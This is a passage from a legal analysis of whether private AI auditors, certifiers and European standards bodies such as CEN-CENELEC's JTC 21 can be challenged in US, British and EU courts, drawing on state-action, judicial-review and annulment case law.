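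In the harshest version, the auditor can fine the developer or block the release of a model. The Fifth Circuit would probably reject this unless the agency could approve or stop each step. The Sixth Circuit would probably allow the fines if the agency could reconsider them from scratch. A block on release is more like the expulsion in Alpine, because a developer that loses months of sales, or its lead over a rival, cannot recover them by winning an appeal. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the block would have to wait for the agency's review. The wait protects the developer, but it could leave a model that the auditor considers dangerous on the market. Congress could give the agency its own power to halt a release in urgent cases.

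The developer could challenge any of these laws early. Federal courts hear only people with standing, which means the challenged conduct has harmed or threatens to harm them and a court can do something about it. Duncan held that the owners and trainers had standing because the Act governed them directly, and that they did not have to break a rule before suing. A competing developer that faced the same auditor could sue on the same basis, and would have a strong due process claim if rivals controlled the auditor. A competitor that merely thought the auditor had been too lenient with another developer could not complain that a private regulator had taken its liberty or property. It would do better to sue the agency for approving the result, if it could show that it had lost business.

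A job applicant rejected by an AI hiring program would struggle to bring any of these cases. The applicant would have to show that the audit caused the rejection, even though the employer might have used the program anyway. If the complaint was that the agency had ignored a poor audit, the court would start by presuming that it cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The private nondelegation doctrine concerns who controls the auditor, while the applicant's real grievance is that the auditor accepted a discriminatory error rate. Duncan made the same distinction in explaining that the owners and trainers objected to who held the enforcement power, rather than to how the Authority used it. An applicant who won would also gain little, because the usual remedy is to take away the auditor's power, which would leave the hiring program with less oversight than before.

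## When must a private auditor itself respect constitutional rights?

A legislature can lawfully delegate work to a private body that owes no constitutional duties to the people it judges. A court can find that the government's supervision of an auditor satisfies the private nondelegation doctrine and still treat the auditor as an ordinary company, which can refuse someone a hearing without violating the Constitution. To bring a constitutional claim against a private auditor, a person must first show state action, meaning that the auditor's conduct can be traced to the government.

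The two doctrines can work against each other. A federal scheme is safest from a nondelegation challenge if an agency makes the final decision, but the Supreme Court has treated a public body's final decision as a reason not to hold its private adviser to constitutional limits. Congress could therefore draft a lawful scheme and end up with an auditor that nobody can sue for violating constitutional rights. The agency would still have to respect those rights when it used the auditor's findings.

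### Nursing homes and a basketball coach

The closest American precedent for a compulsory AI audit is *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes. Under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, federal rules required each home to have a committee of doctors that regularly checked whether patients were getting the right level of care. Patients complained that homes had decided to move them to less intensive care without adequate notice or a hearing. New York paid the homes, regulated them closely and adjusted a patient's benefits after such a decision. The Supreme Court still found no state action, because the doctors had relied on medical standards that the state had not written. The state would have been responsible only if it had forced the decision, or encouraged it so strongly that the law would treat the decision as the state's own.

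An Illinois audit is similar. The state requires a review, and a private professional carries it out, partly by checking the developer against a safety framework the developer wrote. Under Blum, the more of the audit's substance a legislature leaves to private judgment, the harder it is to hold anyone constitutionally responsible for the result.

Public funding does not change this either. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school that got at least 90% of its budget from public funds had dismissed staff who criticised its policies. The Court compared the school to a contractor that builds roads for the government and held, by the same 7–2 vote as in *Blum*, that the dismissals were private acts.

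NCAA v. Tarkanian (1988) involved a private body with far more influence over the government's decision. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), a private association of about 960 universities and colleges, investigated the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, a state university, and found 38 breaches of NCAA rules, ten of them by the basketball coach, Jerry Tarkanian. It put the team on probation for two years and threatened further penalties unless the university removed Tarkanian from its sports programme for that period. The university's vice president held a hearing and had doubts about the evidence, but concluded that the terms of NCAA membership did not let the university overrule the NCAA on which witnesses to believe. The university decided to suspend Tarkanian, who won in the Nevada courts against both the university and the NCAA.

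The Supreme Court reversed the judgment against the NCAA by five votes to four (opinion on FindLaw). The majority reasoned that the university had taken the decisive step, and could have kept its coach and accepted the penalties, or left the association. The NCAA could not subpoena witnesses or discipline a state employee directly, and its rules came from members across the country rather than from Nevada. The majority added that even if the university had no practical alternative, a private monopolist does not become a state actor by forcing a public body to act. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the university and the NCAA had acted jointly because the university had agreed in advance to accept the association's findings.

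The university remained bound by due process, so Tarkanian could sue it. But the official who heard his case treated the NCAA's findings as settled, and the NCAA had no constitutional duties to him. A developer could be in the same position if a federal agency routinely adopted an auditor's findings. It would have a right to a hearing before the agency, but the hearing would do little good unless the agency was willing to reopen the audit.

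### Drug tests on the railways

Courts take a different view when the law orders the private party to act. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), unions challenged federal rules on drug and alcohol testing of railway workers. One part of the rules required railways to have workers' blood and urine tested after major accidents. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a railway obeying this requirement acted as the government's agent, so the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applied to the tests.

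Another part allowed breath and urine tests on workers who had broken certain safety rules. The Court found state action here too, because the government had done more than permit the tests. The rules overrode conflicting state laws and union agreements, barred railways from bargaining away their power to test, and gave the federal regulator a right to the samples and results. Workers who refused a test had to leave safety-sensitive duties.

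The unions still lost, because the Court decided that public safety justified the tests, even without a warrant or any suspicion of a particular worker. A claimant who proves that a private body must respect a right still has to show that the body violated it.

### Amtrak and a television channel

A court can also ask whether the body is really private, instead of looking at a particular act. Michael Lebron had arranged to put up a billboard at a station run by Amtrak, the national passenger rail company, which rejected the display because it was political. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, even though the law that created it said it was not a government agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, Amtrak met the test because Congress had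 created it by statute to pursue governmental objectives and had kept permanent authority for the government to appoint most of its directors.

Few auditors or standards bodies would meet the Lebron test, since most existed before the laws that rely on them and choose their own boards. The horse-racing Authority failed it for similar reasons. A 2015 ruling, which like Lebron concerned Amtrak, also considered the government's influence over the company's daily operations and budget. Some lower courts have since looked at a body's whole relationship with the government rather than only at Lebron's three elements.

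A private body can also become a state actor if public officials largely run it. The U.S. Supreme Court reached that conclusion about a school sports association, whose members were mostly public schools in one state, in Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association (2001). The case might matter for an AI standards committee made up largely of state officials, but most members of these committees usually come from industry.

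The most recent major case, *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019), made it harder to sue private bodies that government has selected for a task. New York requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City chose a private nonprofit to run those in Manhattan. Two producers said that the nonprofit had punished them for a film criticising it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit, because running such channels is not something that only governments have traditionally done. According to Justia's summary, the majority compared the city's choice to a government licence, contract or monopoly, none of which is enough to bind a private body unless it performs a traditional and exclusive public function. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the nonprofit had accepted the city's responsibilities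 and should therefore have been bound by the First Amendment.

Private firms have audited companies and tested products for well over a century, so AI auditing would almost certainly fail the majority's test in Halleck, which covers only functions that government has traditionally and exclusively performed. Connecticut's approval of a verification organization would not make that organization a state actor under Halleck either.

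### Britain: the Takeover Panel

British courts place more weight on what a body does. In the leading case, R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin (1987), Datafin was bidding against another company for a printing business. It complained to the Takeover Panel, which oversaw takeovers in London, that its rival had broken the Panel's code by acting together with another investor. The Panel rejected the complaint. The Panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the bidders, but other organisations, including a government department and the Stock Exchange, would use their own powers against companies that broke its code.

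The Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel's decisions. The government had deliberately limited its own legislation on takeovers and made the Panel the centrepiece of regulation. Datafin lost on the facts, and the judges said they would in most cases let the Panel's decision stand and correct its approach for future cases. Still, the ruling let a competitor ask a court to examine a private body's leniency towards a rival, which would be difficult in the United States.

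Later courts have struggled to say how far Datafin reaches. In *Public Functions and Amenability*, a survey of the case law, Alexander Williams finds no single test. Judges weigh how closely the body is tied to government, how much power it has, whether the state would step in if the body did not exist, and sometimes whether the claimant has another remedy. One judge admitted that the answer is often "as much a matter of feel" as of criteria.

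Contracts are usually the biggest obstacle to challenging a private regulator under public law. When the Aga Khan challenged the Jockey Club, which then regulated British racing, over a disqualified horse, the Court of Appeal rejected his challenge because the Club's power came from the agreement of participants. One judge accepted that people in the sport had no real choice but added that "nobody is obliged to race his horses in this country". A developer that needs a certificate to sell its product could expect a similar answer if the law left it free to stay out of the market.

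One exception came in 2013, when the High Court was willing to review private examination boards over grades for GCSEs, the exams taken in England at about sixteen, although the boards dealt with schools under contract. The court thought the boards' function was clearly public because grades could affect pupils' life chances, but the claimants lost on the merits. This is the most helpful British precedent for people judged by an AI system, because the pupils, too, had no contract with the body that made the decision.

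### The Human Rights Act and the care home

Ordinary judicial review mostly concerns legality, rationality and fair procedure. Claimants who want to rely directly on the European Convention on Human Rights use the Human Rights Act 1998. Section 6 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with Convention rights, and its definition of a public authority includes any person "certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature". A private company that performs public functions can therefore have human-rights duties, but the section exempts its private acts.

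In YL v Birmingham City Council (2007), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, read the test narrowly. YL was an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. The council had a duty to arrange her care and paid a private company, Southern Cross, to house her in one of its care homes. When the company tried to remove her after a dispute with her family, she relied on her right to respect for her home. Three of the five judges held that the company was not performing a public function because it was a commercial business acting under a contract, and providing care was distinct from the council's duty to arrange it. Lord Bingham and Baroness Hale dissented, stressing that the state had taken responsibility for people in need and was paying for their care.

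Parliament reversed the result in 2008 by legislating that care homes perform a public function when they house people under arrangements made by a public authority. It later replaced that provision with one covering more kinds of social care, but it did not change the general test in section 6. YL is still the law outside social care, and a company hired to certify AI systems could rely on the case's distinction between arranging a service and providing it.

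### KPMG and the Barclays customers

The British case most like an AI audit arose from a banking scandal. Barclays and other banks had sold small businesses unsuitable products meant to protect against changes in interest rates. Barclays agreed with the financial regulator, now the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to compensate customers. The regulator insisted that an independent reviewer check every offer, and Barclays appointed the accounting firm KPMG with the regulator's approval. Barclays could not make an offer unless KPMG judged it appropriate, fair and reasonable.

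Holmcroft Properties received an offer that excluded some of the losses it claimed. It complained that KPMG had approved the offer using bank documents that Holmcroft had not seen, and asked for judicial review.

In 2016 the High Court declined, "not without some hesitation", to apply public law to KPMG. The judges accepted that KPMG's work formed part of the regulator's own, since KPMG reported to the regulator and Barclays would never have given KPMG a veto without the regulator's pressure. But Barclays had joined the scheme voluntarily, KPMG's power came from a contract, and the bank rather than the regulator had chosen KPMG. The regulator would also not have had to do the work itself if no reviewer had been available. Simm and Preece (2016) note in *Private bodies and public law* that even if public law had applied to KPMG, the judges would have shaped its duties to fit its contract with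 the bank.

In 2018 the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court's result but criticised its reasoning. According to the solicitors Carter and Williams, Lady Justice Arden thought the High Court had concentrated too much on the source of KPMG's power. She accepted that KPMG's work as reviewer was part of the system of regulation. The deciding factor was that the customers were pursuing private claims for compensation. They could reject an offer and sue the bank, and KPMG's approval did not alter their legal rights. CMS's *Court of Appeal upholds decision that a private company is not amenable* adds that Holmcroft's time to sue the bank had already run out when KPMG confirmed the offer. The court criticised Holmcroft for not starting a precautionary claim earlier.

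Most of the High Court's points would also protect an AI audit firm hired by a developer, although the Barclays scheme was voluntary and an AI audit might be compulsory. Arden's reasoning would protect the firm much less, because an AI safety audit is meant to protect the public, not to help settle a private claim. People harmed by the system also often receive no settlement offer that they could refuse. A judge could distinguish Holmcroft on that ground.

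The High Court was also reassured that customers could complain to the regulator and that a court could then review how it handled the complaint. A later case suggests that this route may offer little protection. In 2021 the FCA decided not to seek further compensation from the banks in the scheme, and a group of parliamentarians challenged the decision. The High Court dismissed the case in March 2025, finding that the regulator had acted rationally and fairly, according to Freshfields' *The High Court affirms the FCA's wide discretion in exercising its powers of redress*. Courts give regulators wide discretion over whether to act, so a claimant who has to sue the regulator instead of the auditor faces a much harder argument.

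### A developer's confidential material

Suppose an Illinois auditor has inspected a developer's unreleased model and security plans, and the developer believes the auditor went too far. The developer could rely on Skinner because state law requires the audit and gives the auditor access to whatever is reasonably necessary. But Skinner differs in two ways. The law there required a railway to search its workers, whereas Illinois requires the developer to open its own files to a firm of its choice, on its own premises if it wishes. The railway regulator could also obtain the workers' samples, while Illinois receives only a redacted report. A court could reasonably rule for either side.

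If the court found state action, the developer would still have to show that the inspection was unreasonable. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished hotels for refusing to show police their guest records on the spot, because the hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before complying. An Illinois developer that refuses access can raise its objections in court if the Attorney General sues, which probably satisfies that requirement.

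The developer would not need the Constitution for most grievances. If the auditor leaked the developer's secrets to a rival, the developer could sue for breach of contract or under trade-secret law. State action would matter more if the auditor copied files beyond its remit and gave them to prosecutors. Andersen, a lawyer at the FBI Academy, explains that under Burdeau v. McDowell (1921) the Fourth Amendment does not apply to private searches, even illegal ones. Prosecutors could therefore use files taken by a truly private auditor, and the developer would be left to sue the auditor.

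A federal statute lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting under state law, but no equivalent covers those acting under federal law. In Correctional Services Corporation v. Malesko (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let a former inmate claim damages for constitutional violations from a private company that ran a halfway house for the federal prison service. A developer might still get a court order to stop unconstitutional conduct by a private auditor acting under federal law, but would probably have to seek compensation under ordinary state law.

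In Britain the developer would first rely on its contract and on the law of confidence. Judicial review would be more likely to succeed if a statute gave the auditor compulsory powers. Williams cites a private psychiatric hospital whose decisions the High Court could review because the hospital used statutory powers to detain and treat patients against their will. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to respect for the home can cover a company's premises, so a developer could also make a human-rights claim if the auditor was performing a public function.

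### A complaint that the auditor ignored

Suppose a Connecticut resident tells an independent verification organization that a model it verified revealed the resident's medical history to a stranger, and the organization does nothing. Under Halleck and Blum, the resident would struggle to show state action, because the state only approved the organization, which makes its own professional judgments.

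Winning that argument would not help the resident much. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), social workers received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son but left the boy in the home, where the father caused him permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that due process generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence. By the same reasoning, a verification organization could ignore a privacy complaint without violating the Constitution. The resident would have a constitutional claim only in unusual circumstances, for instance if the organization was a state actor and dismissed complaints because of the complainants' race.

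A British complainant has somewhat better prospects. Datafin began with a rejected complaint, and a court that accepted jurisdiction could ask whether the auditor had dealt with the matter rationally and fairly. The Human Rights Act might add a duty to protect, since Convention rights sometimes require public authorities to act against harm caused by others. Both routes, however, depend on showing that the auditor performs a public function. In a 2016 case about a bell-ringer whom Worcester Cathedral had removed from its guild, the judge said it was irrelevant to that question that the decision had seriously affected the claimant or that he might have no other remedy.

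The complainant might have a stronger claim against the body that supervises the auditors. In a 2015 case about the Financial Reporting Council, which then regulated British accountants and auditors, both sides accepted that courts could review its decisions, partly because without the Council the government would have had to intervene. An organisation that accredited AI auditors for a government scheme would be in a similar position, though the complainant would be challenging its supervision and only indirectly the ignored complaint.

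### Facts that would change the result

In the United States, an auditor does not become part of the government just because the government selects it. A legislature would have to create the body and give officials permanent power to appoint most of its board. Courts reviewing a delegation to such a body would ask only whether Congress had supplied an intelligible principle, which is much easier to satisfy than the subordination test for private bodies. The directors' appointments would also have to comply with the Appointments Clause. British judges give some weight to who chose the auditor, as the High Court did in Holmcroft, but an official appointment alone would probably not be decisive.

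Compulsory access makes a bigger difference in both countries. If a statute let an auditor demand files or enter offices against a developer's will, courts would very likely apply constitutional or human-rights limits to the search. These limits would mainly protect the developer. A court could find that the auditor acted as the state's agent during the search but still treat its conclusions as private opinion, which would not help a person harmed by a lenient report.

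Binding findings would address the problem Tarkanian faced. If an auditor's refusal automatically stopped the release of a model, the auditor would take the decisive step itself, with no public body between it and the harm. American courts might still hesitate to treat the auditor as a state actor. In American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan (1999), a state law let private insurers withhold payment for an injured worker's treatment while a reviewer checked whether it was necessary, and the Supreme Court held that these insurers were not state actors. But the state is less involved when its law only permits a private decision than when it attaches an automatic ban to one. In federal schemes, binding power would also bring back the nondelegation problem.

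A binding finding helps someone on whom an AI system is used only if it changes that person's own legal position. For example, a law might bar lawsuits over a certified system. The certifier would then be deciding whether the person could sue, and its claim to be an ordinary contractor would look much weaker.

### Should the tests be narrow?

The Supreme Court defends a narrow state-action doctrine as a way to "preserve an area of individual freedom". Private bodies would lose some of their own rights if courts treated them as government. If the school in Rendell-Baker had counted as the state, it would have had to justify its staffing decisions under the First Amendment, and an audit firm treated as the state would face the same burden. Firms would probably charge more for government work or refuse it, and a smaller pool of competent AI auditors would be a serious problem.

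Huhn (2006), in *The State Action Doctrine*, replies that the Court has the doctrine's purpose "exactly wrong", because the Fourteenth Amendment protects freedom and the state-action doctrine limits that protection. Kimberly Brown (2016), in *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers*, objects to outsourcing because a rule written by a contractor escapes the constitutional standards that would apply if an official wrote it. Brown gives the example of a company that drafted rules for the Department of Veterans Affairs, and proposes placing private bodies on a continuum according to how much public power they use.

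Consumers' Research weakened part of Brown's argument. She wrote that no doctrine governed agencies that handed rule-making to private parties, but in that case the Supreme Court applied the subordination test to a private company that the FCC itself had brought in. The test protects the government's control over its contractors but not the people whose rights a contractor ignores, so Brown's concern about individual rights still stands.

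A court can also apply constitutional duties to some of a firm's work without applying them to all of it, which weakens the objection that such duties would turn every contractor into the state. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act already distinguishes a company's public functions from its private acts. A certifier could owe Convention duties when it refuses a certificate but not when it hires an accountant. These duties would burden the firm, mostly by requiring hearings and written reasons, but only in work it had chosen to do for a public scheme.

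The best reason for leaving auditors and developers to their contracts is that the developer consented to the terms. A developer picks its auditor, negotiates confidentiality and can sue if the auditor breaks the agreement. A person whose medical history leaked never agreed to anything, so a narrow test for when auditors must respect constitutional rights leaves that person with neither a constitutional claim nor a contract to rely on.

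## Can a European AI standard be challenged in court?

A European AI standard can be challenged in court, but most people could do so only through a national court. CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the standards for the EU's AI Act, are private associations, and nobody can ask the EU's courts in Luxembourg to annul a text these bodies have adopted. But a standard gains its legal force only when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the EU's courts can review what the Commission does. American law mostly lacks a public decision of this kind. The EU's courts have also held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

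### From the request to the Official Journal

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and sent an amended request in 2025. It asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. Before sending a request, the Commission consults a committee of member states and four organisations that it funds to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. CEN and CENELEC can decline the request, and nobody else has a formal say at this stage.

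Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the text. Experts join through their national standards institute, usually for a fee. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write or vote on the text. Anyone may comment on a completed draft in a public enquiry run through the national institutes, which then vote. If the committee rejects an objection, the commenter would struggle to find a court willing to hear the matter, because a draft has no legal effect.

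The Commission often hires outside consultants to check whether a finished standard fits the law it supports. For the AI Act it decided to use its own staff, and outsiders have no part in the review. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how they fitted together. The officials used the consultants' checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Of the criteria the Commission described to the Ombudsman, only consistency with EU legislation would clearly cover fundamental rights.

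One AI standard, EN 18286, has now passed through all these stages. It covers how providers set up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to comply with the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it is the first standard written to support the Act. The formal vote closed on 11 June (iTeh Standards, *EN 18286*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. When that decision appeared, providers still had no cited standard on bias in data or on accuracy, the subjects that matter most to a rejected job applicant.

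After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference. Germany objected to standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces because it thought they did not deal adequately with dangerous substances, and it sued when the Commission did not do what it asked. It lost in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, in 2019 and on appeal in 2020, but judges examined the Commission's answer. A developer, a competitor or an affected person can only ask a government or a member of the Parliament to object for them.

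### Secrecy in the drafting committee

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission which organisations JTC 21's experts worked for, and requested the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it held no such documents. CEN and CENELEC keep these records on their own platform, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to reconsider and then challenged a second refusal in the General Court. It did not do so, having already complained to the Ombudsman in July.

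The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights. She also objected to the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how, a position that seemed hard to reconcile with recent rulings.

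In its February reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because that requirement would keep AI providers off the committee. It also argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

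The Commission cited a survey of JTC 21 in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. The complainant thought a few large companies dominated. Both could be right, because a headcount does not measure how much work each member can do. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), drew on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. The emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to finish on time. Gornet concluded that standards bodies were avoiding hard choices by writing standards so general that they risked repeating the law.

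There is some evidence that some of the four EU-funded organisations do have a role in writing AI standards. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed from the beginning. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its standards work, not only AI.

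The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed the substance of their work. The Ombudsman also suggested ways to make the bodies more open. An ombudsman cannot annul a decision or order the release of a document, so even a finding against the Commission would have left EN 18286 in place.

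### Delegated power

A developer or a rejected applicant could challenge the whole arrangement by arguing that the EU has given private bodies too much power. The limits on such delegation come from Meroni v High Authority (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private bodies run a fund to even out the price of scrap iron. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and answer for them in court, and the Court held that it could not avoid these duties by delegating to private bodies that were not bound by them. The High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under strict supervision, but not wide discretion to make economic policy.

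The Court relaxed this rule for public agencies in United Kingdom v Parliament and Council (2014). EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, when financial markets were under threat. The British government argued that this gave ESMA the kind of discretion Meroni forbade. The Court disagreed because the law set conditions for using the power, required ESMA to consult others and review its measures regularly, and left its decisions open to judicial review. The judges also noted that the EU legislature had created ESMA, whereas the bodies in Meroni were private.

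CEN and CENELEC resemble the Brussels scrap bodies more than they resemble ESMA. They are private, courts cannot review their votes, and the AI Act often gives them no more guidance than the word "appropriate". The Commission's defenders can answer that it has delegated nothing, because a standard has no force until the Commission cites it. But the Commission weakens this answer by saying that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that followed the proper procedure and fits the law. The US Federal Trade Commission was in roughly the same position under the original horse-racing law, which required it to approve any rule consistent with the statute. The European Commission has more room to refuse, however, because a requirement as vague as "appropriate accuracy" can justify rejecting a weak standard, and the Commission can write its own specifications as a last resort.

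The Court of Justice would probably uphold the system, since its later rulings on standards depend on the idea that the Commission is in control. A claimant challenging the citation of a particular standard could then argue that the Commission must actually exercise that control.

### Fra.bo and the private certifier

Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes and sold them in Germany, where a private association called DVGW certified such products. German law presumed that certified fittings met the legal requirements, and uncertified ones were very hard to sell. DVGW withdrew Fra.bo's certificate after changing its testing rules. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on free movement of goods bound DVGW, even though it was a private body, because German law gave its certificates this effect.

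In Fra.bo, DVGW had applied its own standard, and no harmonised standard covered the fittings, although *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) treats it as a case about harmonised standards. The ruling matters more for certifiers than for JTC 21. If a private certifier kept an AI developer's product out of another member state, the developer could sue the certifier in a national court and make it justify the refusal. Someone the product treated unfairly could not rely on the ruling, because free-movement law protects trade.

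Competitors have also challenged standards under competition law. EMC Development, a Swedish maker of a new kind of cement, complained that established producers had used a European cement standard to keep it out of the market. The Commission rejected the complaint, finding that the drafting had been open and the standard was not binding, and in 2010 the General Court agreed. A company shut out of JTC 21, the committee drafting European AI standards, could argue that the drafting was not open, but it would need evidence from the committee, which keeps its minutes private.

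### Standards as part of EU law

The Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (2016) that it has jurisdiction to interpret harmonised standards. Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. Elliott sued under the contract, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for the stone. Irish Asphalt argued that EU judges had no power to interpret a private body's text. The Court disagreed because the standard implemented an EU directive, the Commission had requested and monitored it, and it had legal effects only after the Commission published its reference.

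In Elliott's case, however, the Court ruled that the standard did not determine how a breach of contract had to be proved in the Irish courts, and that the presumption attached to it did not settle whether the supplier's stone was fit for sale. A year later, in a Finnish case about metal parts set in concrete, the Court interpreted a harmonised standard directly and held that it did not cover those parts. Judges can therefore interpret an AI standard, for example by deciding whether it requires separate error rates for men and women. Neither case concerned whether a standard was lawful.

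Affected people had more success in Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd (2022). A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to take filter cigarettes off the market. An EU directive capped the cigarettes' tar and nicotine emissions and required laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. The measuring machines drew in air through tiny holes in the filter, but smokers cover those holes with their lips and fingers and inhale much more tar and nicotine. The EU had never published the ISO methods in the Official Journal, and people had to buy them.

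The Court held that unpublished standards can bind companies that have access to them but cannot be enforced against the general public. The Dutch court therefore had to assess, without relying on the ISO methods, whether the measurements protected health adequately. The foundation also challenged the directive itself, arguing that the tobacco industry had helped write the standards and that the directive violated the protections for children and health in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The first argument failed because the industry's participation was not enough by itself to invalidate the directive, and the second because the scientific evidence offered to the Court dated from after the directive's adoption. A claimant who complains that AI companies dominated JTC 21 would likewise have to show more than industry participation. If researchers discovered a flaw only after a standard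 was cited, their evidence would face the same timing problem, and the claimant might have to ask the Commission to withdraw the reference instead.

In Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission (2024), the Court considered the Commission's refusal, on copyright grounds, to give two non-profit groups four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, that people must be able to read the law, and that this public interest overrode the commercial objections. It did not decide whether the public may also see the papers that led to a standard, as the Ombudsman observed in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In the Commission's view, people have a right to read an AI standard only once it has legal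 effect, which is after the public enquiry has ended.

The ruling also threatens the standards bodies' income from selling their texts. In late 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, challenged the Commission's release of standards that contain their material in the General Court. The outcome matters because, as Gornet and Maxwell report, almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from the IEC. If ISO and the IEC win, the public would have free access only to the standards that Europeans wrote. A win for the Commission might make the international bodies less willing to let Europe adopt their texts.

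### Asking the EU courts for annulment

Governments and the main EU institutions can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision without showing that it affects them. Other people and companies must show that they have standing under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is easiest when the decision is addressed to them. Two small non-profits were able to sue over toy standards because the Commission's decision refusing to release the standards was addressed to them. Any EU resident refused access to an AI standard could do the same, but winning would only get them the document.

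Someone who is not the addressee of an EU act usually has to show "direct and individual concern" to challenge it. Since Plaumann (1963), individual concern has meant that the act affects the claimant because of something that distinguishes them from everyone else. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied this test to families who said that weak EU climate targets violated their fundamental rights. It dismissed their case because climate change affects everyone, and it refused to loosen the test for claims about fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant challenging an AI standard would also fail the test, because thousands of others are in the same position.

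Under Article 263, a claimant challenging a general rule that is not legislation and needs no implementing measures has to show only direct concern, meaning that the rule itself changes the claimant's legal position. The Commission's decision to cite a standard probably counts as such a rule. But the Commission could tell a developer that the standard is optional, and a competitor that losing customers is a commercial effect, not a legal one. A job applicant is affected even less directly, because the provider must first choose to follow the standard and an employer must choose to use the product.

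A maker of biometric systems has the best argument for a direct challenge, because a citation can spare it an outside assessment and so change which legal procedure it can use. It would still have to file against the October decision on EN 18286 by around the new year, because the treaty allows two months, plus a few weeks under the court's rules.

### A question from a national court

People without standing can still reach the Court of Justice if a national judge refers a question to it. Suppose a woman complains to a national regulator that a hiring program marks down women returning from maternity leave. The regulator closes the case because the provider followed a cited standard on bias, and she challenges the closure in a national court. She argues that the Commission should not have cited the standard because it permits discrimination. Under Foto-Frost (1987), a national judge cannot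 declare a Commission decision invalid, so a judge who thinks the woman may be right has to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

The judge, not the claimant, decides whether to refer a question to the Court of Justice and how to word it, although a court of last instance must normally refer if the answer matters to the case. The Court of Justice refuses hypothetical questions, so the claimant would have to show that the regulator relied on the standard. Answers take about a year and a half on average. The rules for hiring systems do not apply until December 2027, so the first case of this kind may be years away.

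The two-month limit does not apply to her, but it could bar a developer's challenge. The Court held in TWD (1994) that a company that clearly could have sued for annulment but missed the deadline cannot raise the same objection later through a national court. Waiting is therefore riskiest for the maker of biometric systems with the strongest claim to standing.

### The standard's content and the Charter

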